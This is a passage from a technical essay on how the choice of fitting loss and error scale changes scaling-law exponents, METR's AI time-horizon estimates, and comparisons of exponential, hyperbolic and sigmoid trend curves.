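Other studies show how much exponents can change when the metric stays the same. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) reran the replication's code using three methods of counting each model's parameters, with results that differed by up to 15%. The best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter. But when they shifted every model's count up or down by a constant of up to 40 million parameters, $\alpha$ ranged from 0.199 to 0.481. Researchers can make a similar error by leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which make up a larger share of small models.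 According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving $E$ out of the formula can make exponents less than half their correct size.

### One name for different metrics

"Huber loss on log errors" can describe quite different metrics, depending on the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models* (2025) uses the original threshold of 0.001, while *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses 0.05. If a typical miss is 1%, the loss is nearly absolute log error at 0.001 and is squared log error for almost every run at 0.05. The fit therefore follows the median at the lower threshold and the geometric mean at the higher one, where it is also far more sensitive to a run that misses by 4%. *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures* (2025) keeps the threshold of 0.001 but applies it to errors in the training loss rather than in its logarithm. It also averages over runs,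 which is harmless if the optimiser's tolerance is small enough.

*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) tried thresholds from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-6}$ on 21 runs and chose $10^{-3}$ because it gave the highest $R^2$, the share of variance that the curve explains. This is a strange way to choose a robust metric, because minimising squared error maximises $R^2$ on the same data and scale, so the comparison should normally favour the largest threshold. Either the $R^2$ used a different scale or different data, or some of the fits had not reached their minimum.

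### Different forecasts from equally good fits

Even with a fixed metric, several curves can fit the runs almost equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four real datasets by the usual method, using Huber loss on log errors with a threshold of 0.001. They then searched for other curves with the same or lower fitting loss and extended them to 300 times the largest training compute. Depending on the dataset, the curves' predictions of the compute needed to reach the same training loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

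Part of this range came from poor optimisation. The usual fits had losses 2% to 180% above the minimum, so the problem Besiroglu and colleagues found in one paper also affects the standard procedure. But better optimisation does not always remove the ambiguity. In an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two curves within 1% of the minimum whose compute requirements differed by a factor of 75.

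These factors are so large partly because the training loss flattens as it approaches $E$. In the refitted Chinchilla curve, the best achievable loss at $10^{26}$ FLOP is 1.88, only 0.06 above $E$. A loss of 1.89 would require less than half as much compute. A forecaster can therefore predict the loss to within 1% and still misestimate the required compute by more than a factor of two.

The ambiguity also makes it hard to tell whether the metric caused a difference between two forecasts. If a Huber fit and an MSE fit differ by a factor of 10 in compute, but the curves that fit almost as well under Huber loss alone span a factor of 100, the difference may depend on where each optimiser happened to stop. A convincing comparison would have to show that different ranges of curves fit well under the two metrics.

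Mlodozeniec and Frei have not made that comparison. They report "anecdotally" that fitting log errors gives better extrapolations than MSE or Huber loss on the original scale, but they consider the best choice of fitting loss an open question. The choice can also limit which optimisers are available. They describe a faster and more reliable fitting method by Czech and colleagues that works for squared error on the original scale but does not directly apply to Huber loss on log errors. A forecaster who uses that method may therefore get worse extrapolations.

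## How the fitting loss changes METR's time-horizon estimates

METR's chart of time horizons depends on two fits with different error metrics. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They estimated each AI model's time horizon from its test results by minimising log loss, a metric for predicted probabilities. They then drew a trend line through the horizons of many models by fitting the logarithm of the horizon with least squares, which minimises squared log error, the metric used in most work on training compute.

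### How METR calculates one point

METR's current suite has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a skilled human about a second and the longest up to 30 hours. METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks and uses the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts as the task's length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked valid human times for 29% of the tasks and used expert estimates for those.

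The AI model then attempts each task about six to eight times, and METR counts each attempt as a pass or a fail. For tasks with continuous scores, METR sets a pass mark based on human performance. Kwa and colleagues also tried using the continuous scores directly, which gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours instead of about one. They thought this overstated its ability, because averaging a score of 0.5 is easier than matching human performance on half the attempts.

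METR next fits a logistic curve that relates the probability of success $p$ to the task length $t$:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

When $t=h$, the probability is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 0.8 gives $(t/h)^\beta=1/4$, so the 80% horizon is

$$h_{80}=h\cdot 4^{-1/\beta}.$$

If $h$ is 12 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 1 hour 11 minutes. With the same $h$ and a steeper slope of $\beta = 0.9$, the 80% horizon is 2 hours 34 minutes.

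METR chooses $h$ and $\beta$ separately for each AI model by maximum likelihood, which means maximising

$$\sum_i w_i\big[s_i\ln p(t_i)+(1-s_i)\ln(1-p(t_i))\big],$$

where $s_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that succeeded. Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks, so METR gives a task from a family of $n$ the weight $w_i=1/\sqrt n$. Without the minus sign that would make it a loss, the expression in brackets is the average logarithm of the probability that the curve gave to what actually happened. Maximising the likelihood is therefore the same as minimising log loss, which is also how developers train language models.

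### Log loss and squared error for success rates

Log loss and squared error both have their lowest expected value when the predicted probability equals the true one, so a very flexible curve fitted to plenty of data would be about the same under either metric. But a logistic curve has only two parameters and cannot match the success rate at every task length, so the metric determines which mismatches count most in the fit.

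Suppose a curve predicts 99.9% success on some easy tasks and the AI model succeeds on 90% of them. On some harder tasks the curve predicts 59.9% and the model succeeds on 50%. Both predictions are 9.9 percentage points too high:

| Observed success | Predicted success | Squared error | Excess log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.0098 | 0.367 |
| 50% | 59.9% | 0.0098 | 0.020 |

The excess log loss is the amount above what the curve would have scored by predicting the observed rate exactly. It is about 18 times as high for the easy tasks. A single failure costs $\ln 1000\approx6.9$ if the curve gave it a probability of 0.1%, while its squared error cannot exceed 1. For small gaps between the observed rate $s$ and the prediction $p$,

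$$\text{excess log loss}\approx\frac{(s-p)^2}{2p(1-p)},$$

so log loss behaves like squared error with extra weight on predictions near 0% or 100%. A small miss at 99% counts about 25 times as much as an equal miss at 50%.

To see what this does to a horizon, imagine a model that attempts equal numbers of tasks lasting one minute, one hour and eight hours. It succeeds on 80% of the one-hour tasks and 55% of the eight-hour tasks. The table shows the fitted horizons if it succeeds on 95% or on all of the one-minute tasks:

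| Success on one-minute tasks | Fitting loss | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Log loss | 14 hours | 43 minutes |
| 95% | Squared error | 12 hours | 53 minutes |
| 100% | Log loss | 9 hours | 81 minutes |
| 100% | Squared error | 11 hours | 65 minutes |

Failing 5% of the one-minute tasks raises the 50% horizon from 9 hours to 14 under log loss, but only from 11 hours to 12 under squared error. A steep curve would predict almost certain success on such short tasks, so the failures give it a high loss. The best fit is therefore a flatter curve, which reaches 80% success at a shorter task length and 50% at a longer one.

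Squared error does not always give the shorter 50% horizon. When the AI model passes every one-minute task, log loss is lower for a curve that predicts near-certain success on those tasks, so the log-loss fit is steeper than the squared-error fit.

### The estimates for Claude Opus 4.6

In March 2026, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* examined how much modelling choices affect real estimates. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest 50% horizon at the time, 11 hours 59 minutes. The task suite has few tasks much longer than that and none over 30 hours, so the data only weakly constrain the curve at long task lengths.

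To test the effect of failures on easy tasks, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes, then refitted the same curve. The 50% horizon fell by a quarter, from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to more than 2 hours. These figures imply that $\beta$ rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. Opus 4.6 was the only model whose 50% horizon fell substantially, probably because its horizon was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

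METR also tried 11 alternatives to its standard fit. Several minimised squared error instead of log loss, including one with the logistic curve and one with a Cauchy curve, which approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly than the logistic curve does. The others included a logistic curve with one slope for all AI models, a Weibull curve borrowed from survival analysis, and a rolling average of success rates. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon, and they differed less for most AI models.

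This spread comes from changing the curve as well as the loss, so the choice between log loss and squared error probably accounts for only part of it. The alternative fits mostly shortened the 50% horizons of recent models, by up to 35%, and often lengthened the 80% horizons, by up to 100%. Both shifts would be expected if failures on a few easy tasks had made the standard curve too flat.

One alternative kept log loss but capped the curve at 99.5% success, to allow for a small risk of failure on even trivial tasks. This changed Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by only about 6%, probably because the model failed more than 0.5% of the fairly easy tasks, so the cap only slightly reduced how much those failures flattened the curve.

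METR had also recently corrected an error that flattened the curves directly. The software maximised 10 times the weighted log-likelihood minus $\beta^2$, a penalty that pulls the slope towards zero. Such regularization can prevent erratic fits when data are scarce, but METR had no good reason to favour a slope of zero. Its correction on 3 March 2026 made the penalty negligible and cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

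Kwa and colleagues reported in 2025 that their trend was not sensitive to regularization. That was reasonable when the strongest model they measured, o3, had a horizon of 110 minutes, well within the range of task lengths. Regularization had a larger effect as models' horizons approached the length of the longest tasks. The penalty tended to shorten the estimated horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, so it also made the trend slightly steeper.

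Changing the loss does not solve another problem with the 80% horizon. In a January 2026 METR post, Kwa explains that a two-parameter curve cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. An AI model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon, even if it does no worse on easier ones.

### Scoring the curves on held-out tasks

METR compared the methods by their held-out error. For each AI model, it removed one family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and predicted the model's success on the missing family. It removed whole families because the model's results on similar tasks would have partly revealed the results being predicted. It repeated this for every family and scored the predictions by both log loss and squared error.

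The logistic curve with a common slope did best on both evaluation metrics. METR explains that the noise from estimating a separate slope for each AI model outweighs the benefit. The common-slope curve gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8.3 hours and an 80% horizon of about 96 minutes. Using this curve changed the 50% horizon by 30%.

Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison on 26 AI models with 12 metrics, which paired each of three task weightings with log loss, squared error and two scores that depend only on a horizon. The score for the 50% horizon penalizes each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer task equally. The score for the 80% horizon penalizes a failure on a shorter task four times as much as a success on a longer one. These scores are noisy at a single probability, so they averaged each over probabilities up to 5 percentage points away.

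Such scores are useful because they test the number METR publishes instead of the whole curve. Squared error can be written as a sum of these scores with equal weight on every probability level. Log loss can be written as a similar sum, but with about 25 times as much weight on the 99% level as on the 50% level. A curve could therefore have a good log loss because it fits the easy tasks well and still put the 50% horizon in the wrong place.

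The common slope did better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of the 12 metrics. The exception was the 50% score with all tasks weighted equally, but the common slope did better on that score under the other two weightings. This is good evidence for the common slope, though the 12 metrics are not independent tests because they all use the same tasks.

Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and log task length with a flexible curve shared by all AI models. This curve did better than the common-slope logistic on every metric. According to their fit, difficulty hardly changes for tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The curve substantially changed the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's original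 95% intervals, but made almost no difference for the strongest models. The comparison for the strongest models did not include METR's separate slopes, so it does not contradict the 30% change for Opus 4.6.

Repeated attempts at the same task also provide less information than independent attempts would. If attempts were independent, the common-slope curve would imply that an AI model gets the same result on every attempt at about 60% of tasks, but the actual share was 83%. Running each task more often would therefore do little to show which curve is right, while adding different tasks could help a good deal.

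### Task selection and noisy task lengths

METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. To estimate this uncertainty, it resamples task families, tasks and attempts thousands of times and recalculates the horizon each time. The resulting 95% intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, and further for the best models. Claude Opus 4.5's original estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The difference between 12 hours and 8.3 hours is small compared with these intervals.

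*How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 LessWrong post, counts only 14 tasks lasting one to four hours, the range that mattered most that year, in the original suite of 170. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of those lasting one to two hours but on none of the six or so lasting two to four hours, and its 50% horizon was estimated at 59 minutes. The post suggests that Claude failed the longer tasks because many were cybersecurity contests, and developers were careful about cybersecurity skills at the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite and increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

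Even with the larger suite, a few tasks can change an estimate as much as the choice of curve does. METR has published about 15% of its tasks. When it left these out, most 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of this drop came from a handful of machine learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5. On one, Opus 4.5 had a success rate of 0% and Opus 4.6 had 100%. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how noisy the estimates are.

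The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. The longest measured or estimated lengths are more likely to be too high, which inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models. As a rough check, METR capped all task lengths at eight hours. This shortened recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15%.

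METR also tried a method called SIMEX, which adds extra noise to the task lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to a noise level of zero. The table shows METR's corrected estimates for Opus 4.6 on the full suite, along with uncorrected figures calculated from METR's published percentage changes.

| Curve | 50% horizon | Corrected 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Corrected 80% horizon |
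|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 70 minutes | 76 minutes |
| Logistic, at most 99.5% success | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 77 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Logistic, common slope | 8.3 hours | 7.9 hours | 96 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 68 minutes | 74 minutes |

The longest 50% horizon in the table is 44% above the shortest before the correction and 15% above it afterwards. Much of the disagreement between the curves may therefore come from how each responds to badly measured task lengths. But the correction is an unreliable extrapolation, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes increased it by 150%.

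METR's time-horizon estimates also depend on how it averages human completion times. Kwa says that arithmetic means would be about 25% longer than geometric means. If every task length increased by 25%, every horizon would too, and the doubling time would stay the same.

### One revised horizon and the trend

A large change to one horizon can have a small effect on the trend. Suppose a forecaster has five horizons, measured six months apart, that lie exactly on a line with a doubling time of four months, so the line rises by 0.25 doublings a month. If she then learns that the last horizon should be 35% shorter, correcting it lowers that point by $-\log_2 0.65=0.62$ doublings.

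With least squares on the log scale, the effect on the slope is the size of the correction multiplied by the point's distance from the average date and divided by the sum of all the squared distances. The dates are −12, −6, 0, 6 and 12 months from the average, so the sum of squares is 360 and the new slope is

$$0.25-\frac{12\times0.62}{360}\approx0.229\ \text{doublings a month}.$$

This is a doubling time of about 4.4 months. The next table compares this correction with others. As an example forecast, it gives the date when the fitted line reaches 167 hours, METR's figure for one month of work, if the last horizon was originally 12 hours.

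| Correction | Doubling time | Months from the last point to a 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 months | 15 |
| Last horizon cut by 20% | 4.2 months | 17 |
| Last horizon cut by 35% | 4.4 months | 18 |
| Middle horizon cut by 35% | 4.0 months | 16 |
| All five horizons cut by 35% | 4.0 months | 18 |
| Last horizon cut by 35%, line through the last two points only | 6.8 months | 30 |

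Cutting the last horizon by 35% delays the forecast by about three months. The effect grows as the forecast extends further, and five years after the last point the revised line is lower by a factor of three. Correcting the middle horizon leaves the slope unchanged. The flatter region that Nguyen and Fithian found mainly affects models from around the time of GPT-4, near the middle of a series that starts in 2019. It should therefore matter less for the long-run growth rate than for those models' own estimates.

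The last row shows that a revision matters much more when the series is very short. If a forecaster uses only the two latest horizons, perhaps because she thinks growth has recently accelerated, the correction doubles the predicted time until the one-month horizon. With the longer series, the same correction adds three months.

In a similar comparison, Kwa and colleagues start from o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days, which puts a one-month horizon about 4.8 years later. Halving o1's horizon at the same growth rate would delay that date by 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would delay it by 4.8 years. They also trust the slope more than any single horizon because errors are correlated across models. For example, a suite that happens to contain easy tasks will lengthen every model's horizon. In their data, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50%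 horizons, but the doubling times were almost identical, at 204 and 207 days.

Other ways of fitting the success curves also produce a similar broad trend. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replaced the logistic curve with a straight line in log task length and still found exponential growth in horizons. Another commenter got a similar trend from local regressions, with wider intervals. These checks were informal, but they agree with the arithmetic above. They are weaker evidence on whether growth changed recently or which shape the trend curve should have, since those questions can depend on the last few points.

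The most recent horizons are the hardest to measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. If a series ends with such a measurement, its least certain point is also one of the two points with the most influence on the slope.

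## A hyperbola and an exponential compared under mismatched metrics

METR's trend line assumes that time horizons grow exponentially. LessWrong user Valentin2026 challenged that assumption in August 2025, shortly after METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* (Valentin2026, 2025) reported that a hyperbola fitted METR's horizons much better than an exponential. A hyperbola reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity, and in some of the post's fits that date was only months away. The hyperbola seemed to fit better because the two curves were fitted using mismatched metrics.

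### Growth that reaches infinity at a finite date

The two curves for the horizon $H$ at time $t$ are

$$H=A\,e^{kt}\qquad\text{and}\qquad H=\frac{C}{(t_S-t)^q},$$

where $t_S$ is the date of the singularity and $q$ determines how sharply the hyperbola turns upward. Differentiating them shows what each assumes about growth:

$$\frac{dH}{dt}=kH\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{dH}{dt}=\frac{q}{C^{1/q}}\,H^{\,1+1/q}.$$

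Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so every doubling takes the same amount of time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises with the horizon. For $q=1$, the rate is proportional to $H$, and each doubling takes half the time left before the singularity. With a year left, the next doubling takes six months, the one after it takes three months, and infinitely many doublings fit into the year. For $q=3$, each doubling takes about a fifth of the time left.

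One reason to expect such growth is feedback. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines a mechanism in which AI systems add to the research workforce, which then produces better AI systems. Valentin2026 instead argued by analogy with condensed matter physics, where some quantities diverge as a power law near a critical point. Valentin2026 also pointed to world population, which grew roughly hyperbolically until about 1960.

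He fitted the hyperbola with several values of $q$ and gave these dates:

| $q$ | Date of the singularity | Time from a one-month horizon to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | 1 day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | 32 days |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | 111 days |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | 225 days |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | 362 days |

Valentin2026 took an infinite horizon on these dates to mean that AI could do any cognitive task a professional software engineer can do, not that AI models would become infinitely capable. This is a common way to read such curves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that a hyperbola can describe a process closely for a limited time, and that its singularity then marks a date by which something outside the model must have come to govern the process. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world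 population and got a singularity on 13 November 2026, two days before the date for $q=3$, but population growth stopped following that curve decades ago.

The squared error kept falling as $q$ rose, up to $q=40$, so the data did not favour the small values of $q$ that produced the early dates. Valentin2026 limited $q$ to 3 because exponents of this kind in physics are usually around 1, and because he thought the singularity should come within a few months of the horizon reaching one month. He based the second reason on a claim he attributed to METR's Nikola Jurkovic, that a model able to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability could do any human cognitive task. Jurkovic replied in the comments on the post that he had not meant to suggest this.

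### How gjm corrected the comparison

Valentin2026 had published his code, and another LessWrong user, gjm, found the error in it. The code fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared error on the original scale. It fitted the exponential by least squares on the logarithms of the horizons, then scored both curves by squared error on the original scale. gjm refitted the curves and gave these totals, the first three of them in squared hours:

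| Curve | Scale used for fitting | Scale used for scoring | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola ($q=2$) | Original | Original | 0.2088 |
| Exponential | Log | Original | 1.2915 |
| Exponential | Original | Original | 0.1067 |
| Hyperbola | Log | Log | about 6.9 |

In the original comparison, the hyperbola's error was about a sixth of the exponential's. When gjm fitted both curves on the original scale, the exponential's error was about half the hyperbola's. It was also below the lower figure of 0.141 that gjm had given for the hyperbola in an earlier comment.

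The log-fitted exponential was bound to do worse than the refitted one. Let $S(f)$ be the total squared error of a curve $f$ on the original scale. Let $f_{\text{orig}}$ be the exponential that minimises $S$, and $f_{\log}$ the exponential that minimises squared log error. By definition, no exponential has a lower $S$ than $f_{\text{orig}}$, so

$$S(f_{\text{orig}})\le S(f_{\log}).$$

The two sides are equal only if the same curve minimises both metrics, which almost never happens with real data. Here the right side is 12 times the left, so a hyperbola that fits better than $f_{\log}$ may still fit worse than $f_{\text{orig}}$.

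The inequality also shows when a mismatched comparison can be trusted. If the log-fitted exponential had beaten the hyperbola on the original scale, the conclusion would have been safe, because refitting the exponential on that scale could only have increased its lead. A win for the hyperbola doesn't establish that it fits better, because it had the advantage of being fitted on the scale used for scoring. Rival curves should therefore be fitted and scored with the same metric.

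The improvement up to $q=40$ was already a warning, because a hyperbola can resemble an exponential more closely as $q$ increases. A hyperbola's percentage growth rate is $q/(t_S-t)$. gjm's refitted exponential grows at a continuous rate of 1.84 a year, and a hyperbola with $q=40$ has that rate when the singularity is about 22 years away. Three years earlier its rate was 1.62, so it is almost exponential over the period that matters most to the fit. If $q$ and the time to the singularity keep increasing in proportion, the hyperbola approaches an exponential. If hyperbolas fitted better the more they resembled an exponential, an exponential fitted in the same way should have done well.

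Valentin2026 checked the code, told gjm "you are completely right", and added a notice to the top of his post. He still thought there were reasons to look for a hyperbola, but wrote that no experiments had confirmed the idea so far. He also wrote that a proper fit should account for METR's confidence intervals.

### The same comparison on the log scale

gjm concluded that the exponential fits better on both scales. The figures establish this for the original scale. On the log scale, the number to set beside the hyperbola's 6.9 is the exponential's own squared log error, which gjm did not report. The totals of 1.2915 and 0.1067 are in different units.

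The missing number matters because the uncertainty in METR's horizons, measured in hours, grows with the horizon, so the log scale suits them better. One reader asked Valentin2026 about log error for a related reason, that the last few points would dominate it less.

The effect is easiest to see at the start of METR's series, in February 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. Valentin2026's table is enough to reconstruct his curves, assuming a work month of 167 hours. For that date, the hyperbola with $q=2$ gives a horizon of about 90 seconds, and gjm's refitted exponential gives 0.05 seconds. If the true horizon lies between them, each curve's squared error on the original scale is at most about 0.0006 squared hours. In logs, the two curves are 7.4 apart, so at least one must miss by 3.7 or more, for a squared error of at least 13.7. That is about twice the hyperbola's total squared error of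 6.9 when fitted in logs, so neither curve fitted on the original scale can be relied on for the early years.

For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fit much better than a hyperbola. This supports gjm's conclusion, although the data end before GPT-5.

The choice of scale also changes the exponential's forecast. gjm's exponential, fitted on the original scale, doubles every 4.5 months. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, which used data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gives a doubling time of 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizons. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, growth reaches one month of work in December 2027 at the faster rate and in February 2029 at the slower one. Part of this 14-month gap comes from the slightly different data, but most of it is probably because fitting on the original scale gives more weight to the latest models, which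 had been improving faster.

Researchers who don't know which scale to use can compare the two kinds of error directly. *The Allometry of Coarse Root Biomass*, a study of tree roots, does this by calculating how likely the observations are under each assumption. Squared error on the original scale corresponds to normal errors, and squared log error to log-normal errors. The log-normal density is

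$$p(y)=\frac{1}{y\,s\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\log y-\log f)^2}{2s^2}\right),$$

where $f$ is the curve's value and $s$ the standard deviation of the log errors. The factor $1/y$ converts a probability density for $\log y$ into one for $y$, so that both assumptions are tested on the same quantity. The study then applies AICc, a score that penalises extra parameters, and treats a difference of 2 or less as undecided.

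If the two fits have equally many parameters, the comparison simplifies. The log scale gives the more likely data when

$$s_{\log}\times G<s_{\text{orig}},$$

where $s_{\log}$ and $s_{\text{orig}}$ are the root mean squared errors of the two fits and $G$ is the geometric mean of the observations. Suppose the horizons in a series have a geometric mean of 10 minutes and the log fit has a typical error of 0.3. The original-scale fit would need a typical error below 3 minutes to be preferred, which is demanding when the largest horizon is over two hours.

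Packard (2024), in *Data transformation and model selection in bivariate allometry*, warns that a curve fitted to logarithms and converted back can misrepresent the original observations. He would instead fit several curves to the untransformed values, each with several assumptions about random error, and then select among them. For time horizons, the candidates should include curves with errors that grow with the horizon, because otherwise the latest few AI models will again determine the result.

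### Several curves that fit about as well

With the metrics matched, gjm tried two other curves on the same horizons. A double exponential, $H=\exp(e^{b(t-t_0)}-c)$, looked almost identical to the exponential and had a very similar total error. Its percentage growth rate grows exponentially, so it predicts much faster progress, though never an infinite horizon. An S-shaped curve, $H=a+b\tanh(c(t-t_0))$, had a lower total error, as expected from its extra parameters, and predicts that horizons will level off. Matching the metrics removed a false result but could not identify the true curve. gjm considered the exponential reasonable for short-term extrapolation and advised extreme caution beyond that.

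Later analyses had the same difficulty. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four growth curves to the results on individual tasks, and all four fitted about equally well. The average date for reaching a one-month horizon was September 2028 with exponential growth and November 2027 with a curve whose growth rate rises steadily, while a curve with a ceiling almost never reached it. The analysis also modeled a singularity, but the data hardly changed the probability distribution it had assumed for the date.

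*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared the original exponential and hyperbola using Akaike weights, which sum to 1 and reflect how well each curve fits after a penalty for extra parameters. For METR's 50% horizons, the weights were 0.55 for the exponential and 0.45 for the hyperbola. The comparison left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, and the weights were sensitive to the choice of models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later included a hyperbola among the curves it tested on held-out data.

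Redefining the horizon changed the result far more. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining it as the length of the longest task on which an AI model is still more reliable than METR's human testers, and this definition raised the hyperbola's weight to 0.99. This horizon is the task length at which the success curves of the model and the humans cross, so it approaches infinity as their slopes become equal. Claude Opus 4.5 had nearly the same slope as the humans, which put its horizon at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years. If the humans had succeeded on 50% of 16-hour tasks instead of an estimated 22%, its horizon would have been 36 minutes.

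### The forecasts against later models

Models released after August 2025 provide a small test of the original forecasts. The table compares METR's estimates with gjm's refitted exponential and the reconstructed hyperbolas, all in hours:

| | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's estimate | 2.3 | 4.8 | 12.0 |
| Exponential | 2.3 | 3.9 | 5.6 |
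| Hyperbola, $q=1$ | 2.3 | Singularity already past | Singularity already past |
| Hyperbola, $q=2$ | 2.3 | 6.4 | 20.9 |
| Hyperbola, $q=3$ | 2.3 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

All four curves pass through GPT-5's horizon, but six months later the exponential and the hyperbola with $q=2$ differ by almost a factor of four. The hyperbola with $q=3$ came closest to both new models, and the one with $q=1$ was clearly wrong. The exponential had fitted the earlier data better than the hyperbola with $q=2$.

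Two horizons above the old trend are weak support for a singularity, because an exponential that became steeper in 2025 could have produced them too. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is also uncertain. Without METR's public tasks, it falls to 7.2 hours, which is closer to the exponential than to the hyperbola with $q=3$.

The hyperbola with $q=3$ reached a one-month horizon in late July 2026 and infinity on 15 November. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The task suite used for the table's estimates has no task longer than 30 hours, so it cannot distinguish a one-month horizon from an infinite one.

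## A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons in minutes

A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that begins like an exponential and then levels off below a ceiling. Six months after Valentin2026 predicted a singularity, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons and found that the steepest part of the curve was already in the past. Like Valentin2026, it compared a curve fitted on the original scale with an exponential fitted to logarithms, but it pointed out the mismatch.

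### The fit and its inflection

Ge and colleagues used the 15 models in METR's data that represented the state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. Their sigmoid gives the horizon $h$ in minutes for a model released on date $d$:

$$h(d)=\frac{\gamma}{1+e^{-(\delta_1 d+\delta_2)}} .$$

Here $\gamma$ is the ceiling, $\delta_1$ sets the steepness and $\delta_2$ moves the curve earlier or later. The curve is steepest at its inflection, where it reaches half the ceiling. Minimising the mean squared error in minutes put the inflection on 6 June 2025.

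They scored this curve, METR's exponential and three versions of a more complex model by MSE in squared minutes:

| Curve | Metric minimised in the fit | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | Squared error in minutes | 27.37 |
| METR's exponential | Squared log error | 339.93 |
| Base and reasoning ability, sigmoids | Log loss on task results | 203.69 |
| Base and reasoning ability, flexible splines | Log loss on task results | 511.80 |
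| Base and reasoning ability, exponentials | Log loss on task results | 2,874.67 |

Only the sigmoid was fitted with the same metric used for scoring, which gave it an advantage. Ge and colleagues write that the comparison "is not fair" because the loss functions differ, especially since they scored every curve on the data used to fit it.

The sigmoid would have had a lower MSE on these data even if the exponential had also been fitted in minutes. Long before its inflection, a sigmoid is almost identical to the exponential $\gamma e^{\delta_2}e^{\delta_1 d}$. With a high enough ceiling, it can therefore match any exponential over the observed period, so the best sigmoid never has a higher MSE than the best exponential. Ge and colleagues do not report the MSE of an exponential refitted in minutes, but it would be between 27.37 and 339.93.

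METR's main objection to fitting a sigmoid rests on the same approximation. Early data determine only the product $\gamma e^{\delta_2}$, so a forecaster can double the ceiling, move the inflection later by one doubling time, and get nearly the same curve over those data. METR warns that small differences in the data can then produce very different ceilings. Even at the inflection, the sigmoid is only a factor of two below the exponential that approximates its early part. The claim that the inflection has passed therefore depends on a gap no larger than the error bars METR (2026) usually gives for a single horizon.

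### Separate curves for base and reasoning ability

The more complex model treats a horizon as the product of two technologies. One is the base model. The other is reasoning, which developers add by training a model to work through intermediate steps before it answers. The formula is

$$h=\gamma_1\, b(d)\,\big[1+\gamma_2\, r(d)\,R\big],$$

where $R$ is 1 for a model that uses reasoning and 0 for one that does not. In the main version, $b$ and $r$ are both sigmoids.

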